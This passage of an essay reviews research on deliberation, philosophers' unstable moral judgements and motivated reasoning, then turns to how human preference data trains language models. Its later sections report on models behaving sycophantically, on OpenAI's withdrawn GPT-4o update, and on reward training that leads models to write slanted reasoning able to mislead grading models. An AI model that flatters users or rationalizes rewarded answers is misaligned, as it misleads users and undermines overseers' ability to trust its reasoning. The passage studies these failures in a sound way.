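If Mercier and Sperber are right, political discussion should work best among people who disagree but want to find the correct answer. Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to create these conditions. Organizers survey a sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again.

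The best-known American example is America in One Room. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment. They received briefing papers arguing both sides, talked in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and politicians. A control group answered the same surveys but did not attend, so the organizers could tell whether news events had changed opinions.

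Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that after deliberating, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving government bonds to newborn children fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Participants also felt more warmly towards the other party. The control group did not change in the same way.

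These changes are far larger than any produced by a deadline or a prompt, and they count against the idea that thinking seriously about politics must drive partisans apart. But the weekend combined balanced information, expert answers, moderators' rules and friendly contact with opponents, and comparing participants with the control group can't show which of these caused the changes. People who ate breakfast with someone from the other party may have softened their views out of sympathy rather than because of that person's arguments. A narrower gap between partisans also doesn't prove that anyone judged the evidence better, because most of the proposals had no correct answer.

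*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up about a year later. Participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote in the 2020 presidential election and in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. These voting differences don't show whether the parties' policy views stayed closer together after people returned to their usual news and company.

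### Discussion among the like-minded

Discussion can also widen disagreement. In a 2005 experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group had about six people, all from the same city. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. These shifts appeared in people's anonymous answers after the discussion, so people were not just pretending to agree with their group.

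Psychologists call this group polarization and usually explain it in two ways. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, some of which are new to them. They also learn where the others stand, and may shift to remain good members of the group. Only the second explanation involves loyalty. Under the first, people can reason fairly and still shift, as the earlier example of the two newspapers showed. They would make a mistake only if they forgot that a like-minded group was bound to produce one-sided arguments.

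Like-minded discussion doesn't always have this effect. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, sorted Finns by their views on immigration and had them discuss it in either like-minded or mixed groups. All groups had a moderator, written information and rules for respectful discussion. The opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only with one another. Balanced information and a demand for reasons may therefore provide some of the benefit that Mercier and Sperber attribute to an opponent.

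Mixed groups rarely seem to polarize when the organizers follow these rules. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 deliberative polls, in which small groups had discussed many issues. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, it found no regular movement towards the extremes and, if anything, a slight movement towards the middle.

Some of the benefit may come before the discussion starts. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed an Australian citizens' jury that spent four days considering the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors changed their minds more during the early days, when they visited the site, heard from witnesses and thought about what they had learned, than during the formal debate at the end. A single jury of twelve is weak evidence, but the jurors had days to reflect, while participants in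 most experiments had seconds. However, they had not chosen the question, and they had no published position or reputation that depended on their answer.

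## Professional philosophers as reflective judges

Philosophers spend years on questions that have no answer key, and many have published positions to defend. They also do well on the usual tests of reflection, such as the CRT. Byrd's *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a 2010 study of about 4,000 people by Livengood and colleagues, in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on such tests than those without. Anyone looking for reflective people to judge moral arguments, including those written by an AI system, would probably think of philosophers first. Several teams have tested whether philosophers' verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

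### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers, other academics and non-academics to rate the actions in two moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, and varied which dilemma came first. In both, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push somebody heavy in front of it. These cases are the best-known version of the trolley problem, and most philosophers have met them before. The philosophers in the study had graduate degrees in philosophy, and most came from highly ranked departments.

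The table gives the percentage of each group who rated the two actions the same, based on figures in a summary by Schwitzgebel (2011). The last row covers a subgroup of the philosophers, the 91 with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics.

| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
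| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with ethics expertise | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Most people think Push is wrong whether they see it first or second, but their opinions of Switch are less stable. People who see Switch first tend to find it acceptable and still condemn Push, while those who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match. The order affected philosophers at least as much as the other groups, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

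The study also included cases of moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm. For example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. A third set of cases compared doing harm, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest, with allowing it, such as failing to offer him one. The order of these cases also affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

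A change of verdict isn't always a mistake. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, in a critique that Schwitzgebel (2015) discusses on his blog, point out that a person may learn something from the first case that properly affects how she judges the second. They add that perception is also subject to order effects, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that experts were unlikely to learn much about the trolley problem from reading it once more, and that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. His first reply seems right for people who teach these cases, but is less convincing for the rest of the sample.

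Regina Rini was puzzled that the order of the cases affected philosophers' answers. If you asked Peter Singer whether people who would save a drowning child must also give to the distant poor, he could answer from memory, because he has defended a view on this for over forty years. Philosophers who already had a view of the trolley problem should likewise have given the same answer in any order. Rini suspects that those who changed their answers had never settled on one. She argues that if they also don't rely on these intuitions in their work, the instability of the intuitions does philosophy little harm.

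### Asking philosophers to reflect first

The second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), addressed Rini's objection, which the researchers had seen in draft. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the boxcar.

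Half of the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time for the first case rose from 49 seconds to 98.

Order had a large effect on Switch, which got an average badness rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 per cent with Switch first to 45 per cent with Push first. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46 to 70 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instructions to reflect reduced these effects for philosophers or anyone else. Among philosophers, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the study, and 20 per cent claimed expertise on them. Neither group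 was less affected by order than other philosophers.

The study also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent, so the wording swayed philosophers slightly more.

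The paper's abstract describes philosophers as no less subject to these effects than other academics, which is a little too strong for the trolley cases. Judging from the published percentages, order changed the share of equal ratings by about 14 percentage points among philosophers and about 27 among the others. The researchers report a trend in this direction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ethical expertise does not seem to explain the difference, because among the 99 professors specializing in ethics whose ratings the researchers could compare, the share shifted by 30 points, from 26 to 56 per cent.

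The answers about stable opinions did not fully persuade Rini, because few professionals like to call their own views unstable. She would rather test philosophers who use these intuitions in their published arguments. Schwitzgebel himself guesses that people who have written several articles on the trolley problem would not change their verdicts, and he calls the two studies "hardly decisive".

### Fitting a principle to a verdict

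Philosophers' standard justification for treating Switch and Push differently is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Switch, the person on the sidetrack dies as a side effect of diverting the boxcar, whereas in Push, the death of the person pushed is the means of stopping it.

At the end of both studies, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they accepted this principle. By then everyone in the 2012 study had read the same cases, and the only difference was the order. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that philosophers were more likely to accept the principle if the order had encouraged them to judge the cases differently from each other. The effect was much larger when the moral luck cases were also in a matching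 order.

| Philosophers who accepted the principle | Order encouraging different verdicts | Order encouraging equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 study, by order of Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| 2012 study, by order of both pairs of cases | 70% | 28% |
| 2012 study, both pairs, doctorate and ethics expertise only | 62% | 29% |
| 2015 study, by order of Switch and Push or Drop | 59% | 62% |

If these philosophers had been applying a principle they already held, the order of the cases should not have affected whether they accepted it. Schwitzgebel concludes that some of them rationalized: the order influenced their verdicts, and they then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. The order seems to have helped cause their belief in the Doctrine of the Double Effect, though none of them would have given it as a reason for that belief.

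Inferring a principle from verdicts on cases is also a respectable method in ethics, as one philosopher pointed out in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. A person can judge several cases, trust those judgements, and ask what principle would explain them all. Schwitzgebel accepts that a principle found this way might be true, but he objects that the philosophers' verdicts, and therefore their principles, depended on something they would not defend. Even so, the philosophers may have been making an honest inference from unreliable verdicts, without any wish for the doctrine to be true.

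The larger problem is that the result did not replicate. In 2015, philosophers who saw Switch first were slightly less likely to accept the principle, and the margin of error rules out a 16-point difference like the one in 2012. The new questionnaire replaced the moral luck and life vest cases with framing problems, and half of the participants were told to reflect. These changes might explain the different result. Only 66 philosophers who did not know of the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the effect was still there.

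The 2015 study found a different shift. Philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming someone less personally (32 per cent against 22). So the cases people have just read may affect which principles they accept, but the effect is inconsistent, and only the 2012 study found a large one.

### Why moral questions are open to rationalization

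In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) make a broader argument that doesn't depend on trolley cases. By their definition, a person rationalizes when something that is not good evidence, such as self-interest, both makes her favour a conclusion and biases her search for reasons to support it. Their example is Dana, who gets a $20 note in her change instead of a $1 note. She tells herself that the newspaper seller should be more careful, that he has sold her wet papers before and that everyone keeps extra change. She would not accept these excuses from anyone else.

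They think philosophy is especially open to motivated reasoning for three reasons. People care about the answers, because these affect how they live and how they see themselves. Philosophers get no outside evidence of a mistake, as an engineer does when a bridge fails. And a person's wishes can influence each of the many judgements a philosophical argument requires, such as how plausible a premise is, which objections are serious and whose authority counts, because there is no fixed standard for making them.

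Small biases can therefore add up, a point Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) repeat in a later essay. Suppose a question depends on ten separate judgements, and at each one a philosopher's preference inflates the odds in favour of her view by a factor of 1.2. Her odds end up about six times too high. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she will be 86 per cent confident of her view. A colleague with the opposite preference will give it a 14 per cent chance of being true, even though neither of them has made a mistake large enough for the other to point out.

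The argument that expertise gives no protection against motivated reasoning is weaker. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite Kahan's work as evidence that people who reason more explicitly show more motivated reasoning, but his result with the Cognitive Reflection Test appeared only when participants were given one of two messages. They also rely on the finding by Stanovich and colleagues that bias towards one's own side is largely unrelated to intelligence, which suggests that more intelligent people are about as biased as others, not more biased.

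Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust expected that if ethicists were unusually good at inventing excuses, their stated moral views would match their behaviour more closely than other professors' views did. The match was low to moderate in every group, and no closer among ethicists. This also counts against the idea that training in ethics makes rationalization worse, at least about one's own conduct.

Historical examples can illustrate motivated reasoning in philosophers but can't measure it. Kant argued that servants and women should not vote, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that prejudice led him to the argument. That is plausible, but we can't know what he would have concluded without the prejudice. They also describe cases that go the other way, such as philosophers who accept Singer's argument for giving away most of their wealth, many of whom presumably did not want it to be true.

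Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that rationalization interferes with philosophers' testing of one another's arguments. A defender of philosophy might say that, because of this testing, it doesn't matter why someone believes a conclusion, and that committed advocates may even help by making the best case for an unpopular view. But if a person's stated reasons are not what sustains her belief, refuting them will only send her to look for others. And if most of a profession leans the same way, its members may all miss the same weak step in an argument.

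### Seeing bias in other people

People could discount their own conclusions if they knew when they were rationalizing. The bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, makes that hard to know. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found this tendency in two studies covering many classic errors in judgement. The blind spot was no smaller among people with higher cognitive ability or more careful thinking habits, and if anything it was larger among the more able. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors themselves.

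This finding concerns what people believe about their own bias, and the errors were mostly not political, so it is not evidence that intelligent people are more biased. But it makes self-assessment a poor way to choose impartial judges. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that looking inward for bias could make matters worse, because a person who finds none may become more confident. They are more hopeful about exposure to opposing arguments and predictions that could turn out to be false.

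### Where experts did better

The most favourable evidence for philosophers comes from a preregistered study in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021). Horvath and Wiegmann gave ethicists and laypeople five moral scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended by mentioning the fisherman's death instead.

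In the shark case, the choice of words significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not ethicists'. In Horvath and Wiegmann's version of the disease problem, it affected both groups, though they report in the published paper that the ethicists were again less biased. They found no significant difference between the groups in the other three scenarios or across all five together. When Schwitzgebel asked about multiple comparisons, Wiegmann replied that the ethicists' advantage would remain significant after a correction in the disease problem but not in the shark case.

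So ethicists may resist some framings better than laypeople. Their advantage in the disease problem conflicts with the 2015 study, where philosophers were no less affected than other academics. The comparison groups could explain the conflict, because most of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers had doctorates, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople. If so, the advantage might come from education in general rather than training in ethics.

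The evidence for other reported weaknesses is mixed. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers judged an action differently depending on whether they or someone else performed it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in philosophers or other people, and think it probably doesn't exist. But Butterfill's lecture notes describe a 2020 experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer in which adding an option that should have been irrelevant changed the verdicts of both philosophers and other people.

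Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics against such findings. Philosophers usually compare cases, discuss them and return to them over months, rather than rate one brief case after another with no question in mind. This is a fair reason to doubt that the experiments measure philosophers at their best, but the defense would not apply to a judge who has to score many short arguments in one sitting.

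### Unstable verdicts and slanted ones

Order effects differ from ideological bias because nobody has a political or philosophical stake in reading about the switch before the push. A strongly committed philosopher might be less affected by the order because she already knows her answer. The experiments show that experts' verdicts can be unstable. But the researchers did not vary whether a conclusion was welcome, so the results don't show that experts favour arguments for conclusions they already hold.

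Order effects and shared preferences also need different remedies. If half of a panel sees the cases in one order and half in the other, the order effects will largely cancel out in the average, but adding more people won't cancel a preference that most of the panel shares. If order effects are relevant to ideology, it is because they suggest that experts can't tell what is influencing them. Philosophers who called their opinions stable were as easily swayed by order as those who didn't.

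Personality is a closer parallel to ideology, because it stays with a person from one question to the next. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz report that extraverted experts on free will were more likely to make compatibilist judgements, which treat people as free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Extraversion is not a reason to accept compatibilism, but if it influences experts' judgements, a panel with too many extraverts would lean towards that view, and careful reflection by each member might not correct the bias.

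### What reflection scores say about philosophical views

Philosophers' answers on reflection tests also correlate with their philosophical views. In a blog post summarizing his early work, Byrd reports that philosophers who make more reasoning errors tend towards certain positions, and says he was planning a preregistered replication. The positions more popular among high scorers are not necessarily more likely to be true, although one could extend the argument about intelligence that Frederick discussed to reach that conclusion.

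The correlation alone can't show that reflection led people to their moral views. People who enjoy calculation might do well on the CRT and also like moral theories based on adding up benefits and harms. They would then favour sacrificing one person to save five even if they had never examined an argument for doing so. Philosophical education could also both improve test scores and pass on teachers' views.

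Asking philosophers for their views before and after they deliberate, as in the two-response experiments on headlines, could help separate these explanations. But even if philosophers who began on opposite sides came to agree, their agreement would not be conclusive, because people with the same training may share a mistake.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment comes closest to such a test, although they did not design it as one. Of the people told to reflect, 39 per cent rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Reflection made people judge dropping or pushing the victim more harshly, so they were more likely to distinguish those cases from Switch. They may have noticed a real moral difference, but the instruction to look for "different moral dimensions" may also have suggested that there was one. The order of the cases still affected their verdicts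 about as much as it affected everyone else's.

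## What human raters have rewarded in language models

Most of the human judgements used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came from crowdworkers and ordinary users. When these people compare two answers, they modestly prefer the one that agrees with the user. Training on their choices can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

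### From choices to training

To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, *r*, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

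If two answers, A and B, have the same score, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose A, and if A scores three points higher, 95 per cent. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change them.

Developers estimate the scores from people's choices. If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, the best estimate is that A scores one point higher. A gets the same extra point whether people chose it because it was accurate or because it told them they were right.

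### Which answers people choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that the AI company Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant.

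Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answers crowdworkers chose, though not always the best. They also favored truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with truthful answers. The reward model for Claude 2, one of Anthropic's chatbots, scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. So part of the apparent reward for agreement is a reward for fuller answers. The falsehoods were also unusually strong, because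 the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had not asked the question themselves and could not look anything up. Some may have shared the misconception. Others probably couldn't tell which argument was sound on an unfamiliar subject, which can happen without motivated reasoning.

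Because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. On a test set, its grades matched those of human graders about 92 per cent of the time. The table covers three datasets of human choices. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

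| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third.

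Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them, because much of the preference for agreement involves claims that deserve it. The results for contested moral claims are less reassuring, because people preferred the more agreeable answer in all three datasets and there are no established correct answers to check it against.

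The figures for particular kinds of claim may be imprecise, since the researchers included any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, the margin of error would be around 13 points. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the table doesn't adjust for other differences between the answers, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more helpful.

The datasets also differ in who rated the responses. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF played the part of the user, Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using a public website, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. Any of these differences could explain why Community Alignment shows so little preference for agreement, but so could differences in the questions and answers.

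### How training magnifies a preference

A 59 per cent preference sounds too weak to matter much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically what happens to a preference like this during training. In an idealized version of the third step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If every answer that agrees with the user scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects her, then

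new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(β*d*).

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time before training, and 59 per cent of raters choose agreement over correction. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a *d* of about 0.36. After training, the model will agree about 73 per cent of the time with a β of 5, and about 94 per cent with a β of 10. A model that agrees only 1 per cent of the time before training changes much less, reaching only 6 per cent with a β of 5.

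Whether training makes a model more agreeable depends on how decisively raters prefer one answer to another, as well as how often they choose the agreeable one, because the reward model reflects both. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose the agreeable answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent choose it in the tenth, where its error is glaring. The agreeable answers get 54 per cent of all choices, but their reward is on average slightly lower than that of the alternatives (by 0.09), so light training would make the model agree less. The gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report therefore aren't enough on their own to predict what a model trained on those choices would do.

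Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions, increasingly so as the number of answers grew, and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

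Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may find agreement kinder, even if she knows the belief is false. Or she may hold the belief herself and prefer the answer that confirms it, which would be a congeniality gap like the one the political experiments measured. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

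Sycophancy is different from a fixed political or philosophical slant. A sycophantic model agrees with a socialist about taxes and then with a libertarian. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research on 11 models that, in 48 per cent of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A model could learn a fixed slant if most raters shared a conviction and rewarded answers that supported it, whoever was asking. Research on sycophancy shows that people reward agreement with the user, but it provides little evidence about whether raters also instil a slant in this way.

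### Newer models

Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison of 17 models in which larger size made models more resistant to sycophancy. Training in step-by-step reasoning also made them more resistant, while training them to be better assistants made them more sycophantic.

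Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement when a model should not agree. The most resistant model wrongly agreed in 0.18 per cent of its answers, and the least resistant in 47.88 per cent. Differences this large suggest that developers have a good deal of control over sycophancy, whatever raters prefer.

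The models wrongly agreed most often with users who seemed least open to disagreement. On average, they did so for 34.2 per cent of these users' messages, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages from users who seemed very open to it. Adding a short description of the user just before the message increased wrong agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were fictional and the messages were designed as a stress test, so these percentages don't measure how often the models wrongly agree with people in ordinary use.

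### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

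The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the shorter statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

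Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend much longer with each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is some evidence that experienced judges notice problems that quick ratings miss. But the testers' warning was vague. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. They were also looking for faults in a product, while the users were reacting to answers to their own questions. And since the testers were not scoring arguments for conclusions they held, we can't tell from this episode whether experts would judge arguments for unwelcome conclusions more fairly.

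The preference data also don't show what reflective judges would reward, because most of the raters judged quickly and nobody had selected them for being reflective. Sharma and colleagues wanted developers to go beyond "unaided, non-expert human ratings", but their experiment did not include experts for comparison.

### How agreeable systems affect their users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used personal disputes to test whether people notice when a chatbot flatters them and rate it lower as a result. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

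In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from the point of view of the person in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either supported that person or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or a less agreeable system over eight rounds of conversation. The table gives the differences between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| Effect of the agreeable system | Invented dispute | Own dispute |
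|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the agreeable system's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward answers that made people more convinced they were right in a dispute. In the invented disputes, at least, other people thought they were wrong.

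The effect on people's judgement was larger for the invented disputes, in which they had no personal stake, so a wish to be in the right can't be the whole explanation. Many participants may have accepted the system's opinion as information about who was at fault. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers had told the comparison system for the invented disputes to be critical but polite. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than agreement making them more confident.

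Accounting for people's demographics, personality and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results. Since none of these measures reflection, this doesn't show that reflective people respond the same way. The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches similar conclusions.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and increased their overconfidence. People preferred these chatbots, and the researchers write of participants' "blindness" to the sycophancy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* notes that the work had not yet been peer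 reviewed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), summarizing research in this area, says that participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. If raters mistake agreement for neutrality, asking them to reward unbiased answers may not help.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. A chatbot that mainly mentions facts that suit its user gives her a one-sided sample of the evidence, as the newspapers did in the earlier example.

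### Political slant without partisan raters

A reward model can also favour one side of politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a political slant in reward models that they had trained only to prefer true statements to false ones, so such a slant may not come only from the raters' politics. The training data included science questions, facts from Wikipedia and simple truths that any adult would know. The researchers used 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes.

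The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible causes of the left lean. The first was political content, which made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning statements might share certain words and phrases. This seemed to explain the lean for one dataset but not for the other three.

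The cause of the lean is unclear. Left-leaning statements about climate change may more often be accurate, so a model that had learned to recognize truth should score them higher. The models were also pretrained on a great deal of text and could have picked up political associations from it. And GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so it may have made one side sound more plausible. A developer who finds that a reward model leans left therefore can't conclude that its raters did. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left, and some of that lean could have come from the same unknown source.

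Scoring instructions are another source of slant. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

### Learning to justify what the reward favours

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that training can slant a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. Raters often see both, but checking the reasoning may therefore not reveal a slanted conclusion. Howe and Carroll borrow Kunda's idea of motivated reasoning to describe text in which a model argues for a conclusion its training already favoured, whether or not the model has wishes.

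Researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the others, they rewarded it for recommending either the risky or the safe option, or either an immediate or a delayed payoff. An automated scorer supplied the rewards, so no human preferences were involved. The researchers then gave each trained model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and told it to work through them.

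As training went on, the models increasingly gave the rewarded answer, and their written reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to fit it. One model trained to comply with harmful requests justified writing a racist essay on the grounds that it would anger people and so lead to action against racism. Models trained to recommend safe options justified them even under principles that favoured risk, and models trained to recommend risky options did the reverse.

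Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded how slanted the reasoning was on a five-point scale. In 46 of the 50 examples checked, its grade was within one point of a researcher's. But in the main experiment, Howe and Carroll told the models to state the answer they thought was correct before considering the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. When they told the models to follow the principles directly, slanted reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

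The reasoning also sometimes misled other models. A small model sometimes detected a violation of the principles when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the argument for it. A more capable model made this mistake in at most two of about 60 examples.

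## Whether a reward from reflective judges would favour welcome conclusions

Language models have been trained mostly on choices that people made quickly. A developer could instead ask reflective people to deliberate about an AI system's arguments before scoring them, then train the system on the scores. Whether this would favour conclusions the judges already held depends on how much deliberation improves their judgement and how much it changes their bias.

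### Scoring arguments instead of conclusions

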